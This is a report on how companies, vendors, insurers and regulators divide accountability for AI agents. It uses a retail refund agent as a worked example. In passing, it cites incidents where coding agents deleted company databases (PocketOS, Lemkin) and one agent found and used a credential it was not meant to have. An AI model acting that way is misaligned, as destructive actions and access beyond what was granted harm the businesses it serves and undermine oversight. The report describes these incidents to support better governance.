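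Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* is better documented. Common Paper, which publishes free standard contracts, analyzed 16,140 signed agreements sent by 2,223 companies, including both software contracts and confidentiality agreements. In the year to June 2026, 96% of the software contracts capped liability at one year's fees or a similar single multiple of what the customer paid. The companies all started from Common Paper's template, which probably makes their contracts more alike than contracts in general. Still, the refund agent's cap would be normal for ordinary software.

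Some of the duties vendors place on customers also existed before agents. In its general customer agreement, AWS makes customers responsible for configuring its services properly and backing up their data.

AI vendors seem less willing to promise that their products will work as described, although their liability caps are not unusual. But the same cap leaves a customer more exposed when the software can spend money before anyone checks its work.

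Contract wording is changing quickly, however. According to Common Paper, about 20% of software contracts now contain a negotiated, AI-specific change to the standard terms, up from under 4% in 2024. Many of the changes protect customers' data, for instance by stopping the vendor from training models on it. Others protect the vendor, and one argument now appearing in contracts is that the customer controls how the AI behaves and should therefore be responsible for its output.

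### What insurers exclude

A company that cannot recover a loss from its vendor may find that its insurance excludes the loss too. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. They apply to policies from 2026 and exclude bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, an article by the US law firm Honigman, reports that several major insurers have adopted these or similar exclusions. Some policies for directors and officers now have optional exclusions too, worded broadly enough to exclude claims that executives governed AI badly.

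The general liability exclusions would make little difference for the refund agent, because money paid to the wrong shoppers is a purely financial loss, which general liability policies would not normally cover anyway. The exclusions matter more to a manufacturer whose agent changes machinery settings, or to a publisher whose agent writes about real people.

Technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in providing a technology service, is closer to what the retailer needs. But insurers design it for companies that sell technology, and the retailer only uses it. The vendor may have such a policy, though Honigman warns that these policies often exclude losses from a model's false statements. Cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches and attacks, so it may also not cover an agent's mistake when no attacker is involved.

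Insurers have started to sell separate policies for AI, but few companies have bought them. Customers do not seem to be demanding much more from vendors either. Common Paper found that about 7% of software contracts have required vendors to carry errors and omissions insurance since 2024, a share that has stayed flat even as more contracts required cyber insurance.

### The case for these terms, and the customers' answer

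Vendors have good reasons for limiting their liability. A model developer does not write the retailer's returns policy, set the $200 threshold or decide which accounts the agent can reach, and it may not see what the agent is doing. When customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, Anthropic generally has no access to their inputs or outputs, except with certain models, where it reserves the right to review them for safety. The retailer can reduce its possible loss in an afternoon by capping total daily refunds.

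Price is another reason. If the retailer had a 1% chance each year of losing $2 million, full protection would cost the vendor an average of $20,000 a year, a sixth of its fee. A vendor might be willing to sell that protection for a higher price if its customers' losses were independent. But a flaw in a new model could affect thousands of customers in the same week. Honigman notes that early AI failures have tended to be system-wide errors rather than isolated malfunctions. This also helps explain why insurers are nervous, and a vendor that cannot insure a risk has a strong reason to pass it on to its customers.

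Customers reply that they control less than these arguments suggest. They choose an agent's permissions, but the vendor largely determines how the agent behaves within them, as Clifford Chance points out. Customers often have no contractual right to see the agent's logs or get the vendor's help with an investigation, even though regulators will question them.

Customers also can't count on keeping the model they tested. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI could update its services periodically. If an update materially reduced what the service could do, the customer could leave by giving notice within five business days of being told about the update. That right would have been little use in the holiday refunds case, because the new model could do everything the old one could and was worse only at applying one policy. Developers who use a model directly can often stay on a particular version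 for a while, but the vendor eventually retires it.

The argument that vendors cannot see how customers use their products is fairly strong for a model developer whose model runs on someone else's cloud. It is much weaker for Sierra, which runs the platform its customers' agents work on, collects usage data and can use customers' inputs and outputs to improve the service. Yet Sierra and Anthropic have the same basic liability cap of twelve months' fees. If vendors had based their caps on how much they could see and control, Sierra's would presumably be higher. They seem to have kept the cap that software companies were already using.

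National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) suggests that customers instead ask for terms such as higher liability caps for particular kinds of harm, audit rights, notice of model changes, and a right to return to an earlier version. It also advises customers who keep a human in the loop to settle how this affects the vendor's liability. Otherwise, a vendor might argue that the clerk who approved a $300 refund caused the loss, not the agent that recommended it.

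Customers rarely get the higher caps. Common Paper found that only 6.9% of recent software contracts set a higher limit for particular claims. Another 10.2% left some claims unlimited, up from 1.1% a year earlier, but these typically involved fraud, gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, not errors such as an agent misreading a policy.

Notice of model changes and a right to return to the old version are probably more realistic requests than a promise to pay millions of dollars, because they cost the vendor less. They would also have helped the retailer more in the holiday case. With two weeks' notice, the platform team could have tested the new model against the returns policy, and it could have stopped the wrongful refusals on the first day if it had the right to return to the old version.

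### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act gives some duties to the provider of an AI system and others to the deployer, largely regardless of what their contract says about risk. Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A contract may require one company to reimburse the other for a fine, but it cannot stop a regulator from pursuing the company that had the duty.

A system is high-risk if it falls into one of two groups. The first is AI that serves as a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as some medical devices and machinery. The second is AI for certain sensitive uses listed in the law, including hiring and managing workers, deciding on access to education or public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, and some uses in policing, migration and the courts. A system in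 the second group can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

The classification therefore depends on the agent's job, and a highly autonomous agent can still fall outside the high-risk category. The refund agent almost certainly does. As Farrag and Saber note, the Act's classification does not make coding agents high-risk either, so the agents that deleted PocketOS's and Lemkin's databases would not have qualified. An agent that ranks job applicants normally would be high-risk, even if it never acted without approval.

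The provider of a high-risk system has the heavier duties. It must manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also give deployers instructions for using it.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. Deployers must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. A deployer whose vendor holds the logs may therefore comply and still be unable to reconstruct what its agent did, unless it has negotiated access.

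Under Article 25, a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifying it, or giving a system that was not high-risk a purpose that makes it so. In the first case, the parties may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.

Changing a general-purpose agent's purpose is an easy mistake to make, because it may only take new instructions. Suppose the retailer also asks its refund agent to decide which shoppers may pay in installments. The agent would probably now be assessing creditworthiness, and the retailer would have become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code. It would have to provide documentation and a conformity assessment for a model that it did not train and cannot inspect.

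The original vendor must normally help in this situation by supplying information and technical access. But it does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do in its acceptable-use rules. A retailer that had not read those rules would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needed to meet them.

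A company that builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name is a provider from the start, without Article 25 having to make it one. If the retailer develops a hiring agent this way on a vendor's model, it is both provider and deployer. The Act then requires the retailer and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the retailer needs to comply. A model developer's standard terms may not provide enough of either.

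None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for the regulated products. If a company signs a three-year contract for a hiring agent in December 2026, the contract will still have two years to run when the duties for sensitive uses take effect, so the company needs to negotiate access to logs and documentation before it signs.

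## How do business owners and platform teams divide responsibility?

Vendors' standard terms leave most of the risk with the customer, so the retailer has to decide which of its own people will answer for the refund agent. The head of customer service knows what a correct refund looks like but probably can't read the agent's permissions or logs. The platform team can read both but may not know that the holiday returns period starts on Monday. Published guidance describes each side's tasks in fair detail but is much vaguer about who has to explain a bad result.

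### The allocation in Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework, first published in January 2026 and now at version 1.5, divides duties within an organization that deploys agents among four groups. IMDA offers this division as an illustration, since companies organize themselves differently.

- Key decision makers (board members, executives, department heads) set goals for using agents, decide which uses and what data access to permit, and establish how staff escalate problems.
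- Product teams (product managers, designers, engineers) design the agent, test it before launch, monitor it afterwards and teach people to use it.
- Cybersecurity teams write the baseline security rules that product teams build in, and regularly attack the agents to find weaknesses.
- Users, meaning employees who rely on the agent's output, attend training, follow the usage policies and report faults.

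The retailer's platform team would do most of the work IMDA gives to the product team. The head of customer service is a decision maker because she heads a department, but decision makers' duties concern the company's use of agents in general. Monitoring after launch comes closest to checking whether this agent pays the right refunds, and IMDA gives that task to the product team. PwC Singapore's "use case owner" fills this gap. IMDA's list also sets out tasks without identifying who must explain a failure or to whom, so by Bovens's standard it assigns responsibility and leaves each company to assign accountability.

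IMDA wants deployers to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts with outside suppliers. Deployers should also ask what the agent can do, how it handles data, and whether the product offers a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If the answers are poor, the deployer can build its own controls or give the agent less to do. A small retailer is more likely to manage giving the agent less to do, because it can lower a refund limit without anyone else's agreement.

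The law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that following the framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In May 2026, a member of Singapore's parliament asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its reply, the digital ministry described the framework as guidance (MDDI, 2026).

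Version 1.5 added case studies, two of which show this division in practice. Dayos, a software company, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. It first scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent acts once the employee who raised the ticket confirms, and a designated reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. That seems optimistic, since a person who gets access by mistake could copy the data before the reviewer notices.

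Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks and logs anything outside those terms. The director sets the limits in terms she understands, and the company has a record of her decision for every month. But both companies sell the technology they describe, and neither case study gives an error rate.

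### From approval to retirement

An organization should first decide whether to allow an agent. At the drug maker MSD, the route to approval depends on how much an agent can do alone. Agents with little autonomy get a quick review, those with more get an impact assessment, and those with the most go to the company's technology architects. For the refund agent, the head of customer service would propose the use and the executives would approve it. The approval record should state the agent's purpose, its limits and who accepted the remaining risk.

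The simplest way for approval to fail is that nobody asks for it. Employees can build agents with tools such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio. A clerk might build one to answer complaints and instruct it to accept late returns from regular customers, against the retailer's policy. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) calls the result "rule debt". The company now has a business rule in a prompt, with no owner, version history or tests, and someone will eventually have to find it and reconcile it with the official policy. Agents can also arrive as new features in software the company already uses. MSD restricts these agents to the vendor's own product by default, which limits the damage even if nobody notices the new feature.

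An approved agent needs a named owner. Microsoft's identity system for agents, Entra Agent ID, requires a "sponsor" for every agent identity. The sponsor has business accountability for the agent and decides whether the company still needs it, but doesn't have technical administrator access. A company can name a group as sponsor, which gives every member the sponsor's rights. The agent then still has a sponsor when one member leaves, but a group of twelve managers brings back the problem of many hands. If a company names nobody, the job probably falls to the chief information officer, according to the commentary *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?*. The chief information officer would then be accountable for work in departments run by other people.

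The agent also needs its own identity and permissions. IMDA recommends that the identity be unique, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and listed in a central catalogue. The business owner should decide what the agent needs to do, and the platform team should grant the minimum access for it. As a rule of thumb, IMDA says people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule would not have prevented the Kiro interruption, because Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer, and the engineer's were too broad. The refund agent's permissions should be narrower than a clerk's, since a clerk can approve refunds above $200.

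IMDA's triggers for a review include model updates, new tools, worse performance, and changes in the business or the law. It suggests a full governance review for a model update and a lighter one for minor changes such as refining a prompt. At PwC Singapore, the technical unit watches for model changes so that users don't have to.

Writing the missing test in the holiday refunds case required knowledge from both the platform team and customer service, so the record of a change should name the person who supplied the business test cases as well as the person who ran them. IMDA's example of a minor change seems too lenient for this agent, because replacing "30 days" with "60 days" in its instructions is a tiny prompt edit that changes the refund policy.

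When an agent's owner leaves or changes jobs, the agent becomes what Microsoft calls "orphaned", and nobody manages its settings or compliance. Administrators can appoint a new owner, and Microsoft's notice to them, *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions*, describes reassigning ownerless agents to managers in bulk. Bulk reassignment quickly gives these agents named owners, but a manager who receives nine agents at once may not know what any of them does. The retailer should record that the new owner accepted the agent, not just that an administrator transferred it.

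The old and new owners should also talk before the transfer. According to Microsoft's *Agent Ownership Reassignment* (2025), the new owner can edit or delete the agent and gets the files the previous owner uploaded. The previous owner loses all access, including read access, so even someone who has only moved to another department can no longer open the agent to show the new owner how it works.

The business owner decides when an agent is no longer needed, and the platform team removes it. Deleting an agent in Microsoft 365 also deletes its files and storage, which Microsoft warns is irreversible. A retailer that deletes its agent in January may lose material it needs to answer a complaint about a December refund. It would be safer to disable the agent, revoke its credentials, save its logs and instructions, and delete it later. Leaving an unused agent with a working login is also risky,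 because the login could be misused like the token that the PocketOS agent found.

The retailer may also find it hard to retire the agent. IMDA warns that staff can forget how to carry out a process by hand once agents have taken it over. If the clerks have not approved or rejected a small refund in two years, switching the agent off could stop small refunds.

### Who answers for each of the refund agent's actions

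Companies often divide work with a responsibility chart, or RACI chart. For each action, it lists the one person who is accountable, whoever does the work, anyone to consult beforehand and anyone to inform. A reasonable chart for the refund agent might look like this.

| Action | Accountable | Does the work | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Head of the platform team | The agent, with read-only access | Head of customer service, on which details the agent needs | Security staff, if the agent tries to read anything else |
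| Refund up to $200 | Head of customer service | The agent | Finance, when the retailer sets the limit | The shopper; finance, through daily totals |
| Refund above $200 | Head of customer service | The agent prepares it and a clerk approves it | Finance, in unusual cases | The shopper; the head of customer service, through a weekly sample |
| Change the refund policy | Head of customer service | The platform team edits and tests the agent's instructions | Finance, legal staff and clerks | Executives, clerks and shoppers |

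The head of the platform team is accountable for the agent's reading of orders because the main danger is that it sees or reveals the wrong customer's data, and the usual remedy is to change its permissions. The head of customer service is accountable for the refunds because judging them requires knowing the policy and how much the retailer will spend on goodwill.

The clerk is responsible for reviewing each large refund properly, but not accountable for the review process. If one clerk receives 400 requests a day and approves them all, the head of customer service has to explain why she thought one person could check that many.

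For refunds up to $200, all consultation happens when the retailer sets the limit, so a chart for an agent needs dates as well as names. Finance should review the limit when prices or return rates change. The executives approved the original limit, so any proposal to raise it should go back to them. The agent should not have permission to change the policy or the limit.

### Should one side answer for everything?

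Making the business owner answer for everything has clear advantages. She chose to use the agent, her department benefits from it, and the executives know whom to call when it fails. If she shared accountability with the platform team, the two could spend a week arguing over who was at fault.

But the arrangement works badly for faults in shared controls. Suppose the platform team runs ten agents and a mistake in its login system exposes all of them. Ten business owners would have to answer for the same mistake, though none of them could have found or fixed it. The platform team would face no consequences, so it would have little reason to be more careful.

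At many companies, the platform team may be the only one that can see what the agent does and stop it, which is the argument for making that team answer for the agent instead. But this is partly a choice about how to set up the system. Microsoft Entra lets sponsors enable and disable agents without letting them change the agents' settings. The retailer could give the head of customer service the same power and set a rule for who may turn the agent back on after the security team has stopped it.

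The platform team can also see what the agent does without knowing whether it was right. Its logs can show that a shopper received $180 at 2:14 p.m., but to know whether the shopper was entitled to the money, someone has to understand the returns policy and perhaps look at a photograph of a damaged lamp. If the platform team had to answer for every such payment, it would have good reason to block any agent whose work it didn't understand.

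The better arrangement is for the business owner to answer to executives for the agent's purpose, rules and results. The head of the platform team answers to both the executives and the business owner for whether the permissions, tests, logs and off switch work. In the holiday case, the head of the platform team would have to explain the missing test. If the platform team had asked the business owner for test cases and received no reply, she would have to explain why she didn't respond.

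To do this, she needs at least the rights to read the agent's logs in a form she can understand, to delay a change until someone has tested it against her policies, and to switch the agent off. Without these rights, she is in much the same position as the chief information officer who answers for other people's departments.

### Which records show that a person took responsibility?

If the executives later ask who checked a decision, the answer depends on what the retailer's systems recorded. Farrag and Saber studied this question in software development, where record-keeping is unusually thorough. Their 121 archived sources covered the documentation for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the related GitHub controls, and vendors' terms. For each of nine steps in a code change, from assigning the task to deploying the result, they asked who may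 act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

The records show what people and agents did, but not whether anyone did the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review, but not what the reviewer examined or whether they approved the change or only commented. GitHub keeps the entries for 180 days.

The name on a record can mislead readers about whether a person or an agent acted. Copilot's changes list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and they link to the agent's session log. Claude Code, however, can reply to reviewers from the person's own GitHub account, and only a label in the text shows that the agent wrote the reply. Cursor's agent, which can approve low-risk changes, may act under the account of the person who set it up. The researchers found no evidence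 that GitHub would mark such an approval as an agent's. On September 1, 2026, GitHub announced that customers could also let its own review agent approve changes, though the option is off by default.

Some controls require a person to act. GitHub does not let Copilot's cloud agent approve or merge its own change, and the person who asked for the change can't approve it either. By default, someone with permission to edit the code must also click a button before automated workflows run on the agent's work. But the button works whether or not that person has read the changes. Of the fifteen mechanisms that require a check, customers can switch thirteen on or off or may be able to bypass them.

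The study covers what vendors document, and companies may keep better records than the documentation describes. Existing documentation is also easy to miss. Later readers refuted five of the paper's original eight claims that something was undocumented, and the revised paper corrects them. As evidence from practice, the paper cites Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 code changes written by agents and found that 5.5% of those that projects accepted had no visible trace of interaction with a reviewer.

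When a clerk approves a $300 refund, the retailer could record not just the approval but also what the clerk saw, which rule applied and why the clerk approved it. IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk actions. Farrag and Saber acknowledge the objection that a compulsory record may only show compliance. A clerk who has to type a reason 200 times a day will probably paste in the same sentence each time.

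Requiring written reasons makes more sense for unusual refunds and for decisions that authorize thousands of payments at once, such as setting the $200 limit or accepting a new model. A signed decision, kept with the test results the signer saw, is likely the best evidence the retailer will have that a person took responsibility for a $180 refund. Terminal 3's monthly payroll credential is a version of this approach.

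### When accountability can move with the work

The retailer might avoid some of these problems by buying more of the process from outside, but it may still be accountable for the work. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that AI agents make it much cheaper to combine services from different companies, but that accountability passes to the supplier only if the customer can check the output cheaply and responsibility for it can be transferred, for instance through a warranty, certification or insurance. Otherwise, the customer should expect to keep the accountability, along with the evidence, review and sign-off that go with it.

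Extracting data from standard documents usually meets both conditions, because the customer can compare the result with the original and the supplier can promise a level of accuracy. A lawyer's court filing fails the second condition, because the lawyer remains responsible for it even if every citation is correct. Many processes contain both kinds of work. For example, a company can buy a risk score for a potential supplier, but its own managers still have to approve the supplier, because they answer for the contract and any exceptions to policy.

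The refund agent's work could be divided in a similar way. The retailer could buy scores that estimate whether returns are fraudulent and check them against what later happened. The vendor's liability cap and the CMA's position on agents would make it harder for the retailer to transfer responsibility for the refund decision.

Hydari and Muzaffar wrote mainly about boundaries between companies, but their argument also supports the split in the refund agent's chart. The platform team can be accountable for access to orders because others can easily check the permissions and the team can correct them. It is harder to check whether a goodwill refund was sensible, and that decision belongs to customer service.

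They also warn against moving the work without keeping the means to account for it. The retailer would do better to keep its own copy of the logs, the approvals and the rules in force on each date, even if it buys everything else.

Their paper is theoretical, and they chose its examples to illustrate contrasts, not to test the theory. They expect the boundary to shift as checking gets cheaper and as certification and insurance develop. Insurers' new exclusions for AI suggest that responsibility for an agent's mistakes is still hard to transfer.

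## What jobs exist to supervise agents, and what authority do they carry?

The head of customer service answers for the refund agent, but she has a department to run and can't spend her days reading the agent's logs, so she will probably ask someone else to watch it. Companies, consultants and business writers have given that person a confusing variety of titles, and it is rarely clear from a title alone whether its holder may switch the agent off.

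### The new titles

In the Harvard Business Review article *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, Srinivasan and Wei (2026) describe the agent manager as a leader responsible for how agents learn, work together, perform and stay safe alongside people. They compare the job to that of the product manager, which emerged with the software industry. In *Meet the Agent Manager*, Hultenius (2026), writing for the consultancy Sogeti, argues that once agents carry out tasks and no longer just suggest things, someone has to be responsible for how they behave over time.

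Agent operations, or "AgentOps", is the more technical version of the job. It is named after "DevOps", the practice of having the same people build and run software. AlgeriaTech's *What The New Role Actually Is* treats "AgentOps Engineer", "AI Agent Oversight Engineer" and "AI Agent Manager" as overlapping titles for people who monitor, coordinate, retrain and govern agents, so an "agent manager" may be a business manager at one company and an engineer at another.

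A third job is to control what agents can access. *The Agentic Opportunity*, a guide by KPMG and the Institute of Internal Auditors Singapore, recommends "Entitlement Gatekeepers". The company decides who can authorize an agent to execute transactions or open sensitive databases, and it treats agents as strictly as staff with unusually broad access. A gatekeeper who reviewed only the permissions given to agents would have missed the token in the PocketOS case, because the founder had created it to manage web domains. The guide also recommends kill switches but doesn't specify who should be able to use them.

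AI governance leads and chief AI officers work further from any one agent. A governance lead typically maintains the company's rules for AI and its list of approved systems, while a chief AI officer is the executive in charge of AI across the company. Either might decide whether the retailer may have a refund agent, but they are unlikely to notice when it starts refusing valid returns.

The retailer could divide the work and the authority like this:

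| Job | Daily work | Reports to | Power to stop the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent manager | Samples refunds and refusals, reads complaints, requests changes to the instructions | Head of customer service | Can pause it immediately |
| Agent operations engineer | Watches for faults, tests new models, maintains the logs | Head of the platform team | Can pause it immediately; restarts it once the agent manager agrees |
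| Permissions gatekeeper | Grants or refuses access to payments and customer records | Head of security | Can revoke its access, which stops payments |
| AI governance lead | Checks that each agent has an owner and an up-to-date review | Head of risk | Can refuse approval, and can ask the others to pause a running agent |
| Chief AI officer | Decides which uses of AI the company will fund and allow | Chief executive | Can order a shutdown of any agent |

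A small retailer would give several of these jobs to one person. This works, but whoever wants the agent to have more access should not also grant it.

### How common are these jobs?

GTMnow's *The Agent Operator*, an article for people in sales and marketing, gives three examples of companies hiring for what it calls the agent operator, under different titles. The AI company xAI was looking for a "Head of GTM, Systems and Agents", and the software company Notion for a "GTM AI and Innovation Manager". Zapier, which makes automation tools, had hired a "Director of GTM Innovation". (GTM stands for "go-to-market", meaning sales and marketing.)

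These jobs are hard to count by title because only xAI's title mentions agents. A search for "agent" would miss the other two, and a search for "innovation" would include many people who have never supervised an agent. We also can't tell from three hires at technology companies how common the role is elsewhere.

According to GTMnow, most sales and marketing teams already have someone supervising agents without the title, budget or tools. That claim is an impression, but two of the company accounts in Singapore's framework fit it. Terminal 3's human resources director sets the payroll agent's limits every month, so she is in effect a permissions gatekeeper. At Dayos, a designated reviewer audits a sample of the IT agent's tickets every two weeks. Digidai's *Manager Who Had to Onboard a Nonemployee* (2026) likewise predicts that many companies will add the work to existing managers' jobs and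 never advertise for an "AI Agent Manager." This is cheaper than hiring, but it only works if the manager gives up other work.

The bigger claims are mostly forecasts, and some come from companies that sell agents. Microsoft's 2025 Work Trend Index popularized the idea that workers will become "agent bosses", who set goals for agents and assign them tasks. ContentGrip's *The marketer's new job title* applies the idea to marketing staff as though it had already happened. Ungashick (2026) notes in *What Does an "AI Agent Manager" Actually Do?* that Wei, who co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article, is chief operating officer of Salesforce's agent business. Companies that sell agents benefit when customers think of them as staff who need a manager rather than as software that needs more testing, though Wei and Microsoft may turn out to be right.

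Digidai cites a 2026 report by the consultancy Mercer in which 82% of top executives believed that the future of human resources lay in managing people and digital agents side by side. This figure measures opinion, so it doesn't show whether the executives had hired anyone to do that work.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms and does not sell agents, published a similar forecast in July 2026. Its Mills Review of AI in retail finance predicts that employees will shift from making decisions to monitoring systems and intervening when necessary, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

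### The moral crumple zone

Monitoring a system and intervening when necessary is an old job in aviation and nuclear power, and the people who do it have often fared badly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who took the blame after accidents involving automation. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

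One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the plane's computers handed control to the pilots. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. It then tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

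The French investigators described several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the system gave them, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do.

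The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 followed a similar pattern. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, and early headlines blamed human error. The control room had no direct gauge for the level they needed to know, and the indicator they relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but kept the reactor running.

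Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer overall. She objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error, not that of the people who designed the controls or postponed the maintenance.

Not every accident with a machine produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish thinks the technicians escaped blame partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to software. By contrast, when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might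 face charges. Federal investigators reported only two months later that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

### A junior supervisor for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer hires a recent graduate to supervise the refund agent, which decides 3,000 requests a day. If he checked every decision in an eight-hour shift, he would have less than ten seconds for each. His dashboard shows how many refunds the agent paid and what they cost. He can report a problem to the platform team, but he can't pause anything.

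Suppose he is in the job when the vendor's new model starts refusing holiday returns. Nobody has told him about the change. His dashboard doesn't show refusals, so he sees only that refunds are costing less, which looks like good news. Two weeks later the executives ask who was supervising the agent, and he is the only person with "supervisor" in his job title.

The heads of the platform team and customer service both have more to explain than he does, but they outrank him and will be present when the executives discuss what happened. As in the experiments described earlier, his share of the blame may depend on who else the executives consider, so his best protection is an account of the incident that includes everyone who had a part in it.

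Four things would have made his job a real one.

His manager should set how many decisions he checks each day and accept in writing that nobody checks the rest. If he checks 100 a day, he has nearly five minutes for each.

**Information.** He needs to see refusals and complaints as well as payments, to hear about a new model before it goes live, and to know what a wrong refusal looks like. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) say most company training on AI has covered basics such as writing prompts, and they don't expect that to be enough as systems become more autonomous.

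The supervisor should be able to pause the refund agent himself and send its requests to the clerks. The EU AI Act's requirement for competent overseers with real authority doesn't cover this agent, so the retailer has to choose to give him this power. It also needs enough clerks to make a pause practical, because he will hesitate to send them 3,000 requests a day if they can handle only 500.

The supervisor needs protection when he uses his authority to pause the agent. If he pauses it for an afternoon and nothing was wrong, everyone sees the delay and knows who caused it. He may never hear about a faulty agent he left running, so a sensible supervisor waits too long. The retailer should tell him in advance that it expects some unnecessary pauses and won't hold a reasonable one against him.

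In their guide, KPMG and IIA Singapore similarly advise companies to reject a blame culture and treat AI failures as "learning moments, not punishable offences". But the guide also quotes a KPMG partner who believes that "whoever does the work owns the output". That rule works well for an analyst who uses a chatbot to write a report, but it fits the supervisor badly, because the agent did the work and he saw perhaps 100 of 3,000 decisions.

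Protection shouldn't cover everything. He should be judged on what he knew and what he was able to do about it. If he had seen the refusals, understood them and told nobody, he would be accountable for not reporting them.

### Naming an executive instead

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) for financial firms in 2016, in response to problems that emerged in the financial crisis. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the regime identifies a firm's senior decision-makers and ensures they are clear about what they answer for. The Authority supervises banks and insurers and enforces the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority.

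Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a manager who fails to take the steps regulators could reasonably expect to prevent a rule breach in the manager's area of responsibility. Managers must also take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control. A bad outcome alone is therefore not enough to penalize a manager. The FCA's guidance refers to "personal culpability", which depends on whether the conduct was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard.

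PA Consulting points out that the regime already lets senior managers delegate and outsource work, provided that they oversee it and have evidence of doing so. Using an outside vendor doesn't transfer their duty. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA, in its November 2026 expectations for agents, emphasized that accountability stays with the regulated firm and its senior management.

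The regulators have declined to create a dedicated senior manager role for AI, so appointing a chief AI officer would not settle who is accountable for a bank's agents. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the head of operations, who usually runs technology, and on the chief risk officer. But it doubts that other managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to those two. If an agent handles insurance claims, the executive in charge of claims could also be held accountable.

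What counts as a reasonable step is less clear. Based on past cases about computer systems, Addleshaw Goddard thinks managers must examine what a tool is for and what it depends on, test it properly, approve it carefully, and monitor how it performs. In the firm's example, a manager approves a tool that did well in a pilot, after hearing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. Customers now wait two days for a decision that used to take a month, and 95% get the same result as before, but the other 5% suffer serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't culpable, but thinks the point is arguable.

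Some in the industry object that holding managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand is too burdensome. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA replies that firms can reasonably expect managers to understand the risks in their own areas. An executive who answers for a vendor's opaque model could, like a junior supervisor, be blamed for failures she had little control over. But unlike the junior supervisor, she could have refused to deploy the agent or paid for more testing, and the reasonable-steps test gives her a defense.

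No one knows yet whether that defense would work for an AI failure. An FCA official told Parliament that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI, but as of about July 2026 no enforcement case had set a precedent, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*. Cases of any kind are rare. In 2024 the PRA fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808 for failings unrelated to AI. JD Supra counted this as only the third successful action against a senior manager under the regime's conduct rules since 2016, and the second to address reasonable steps.

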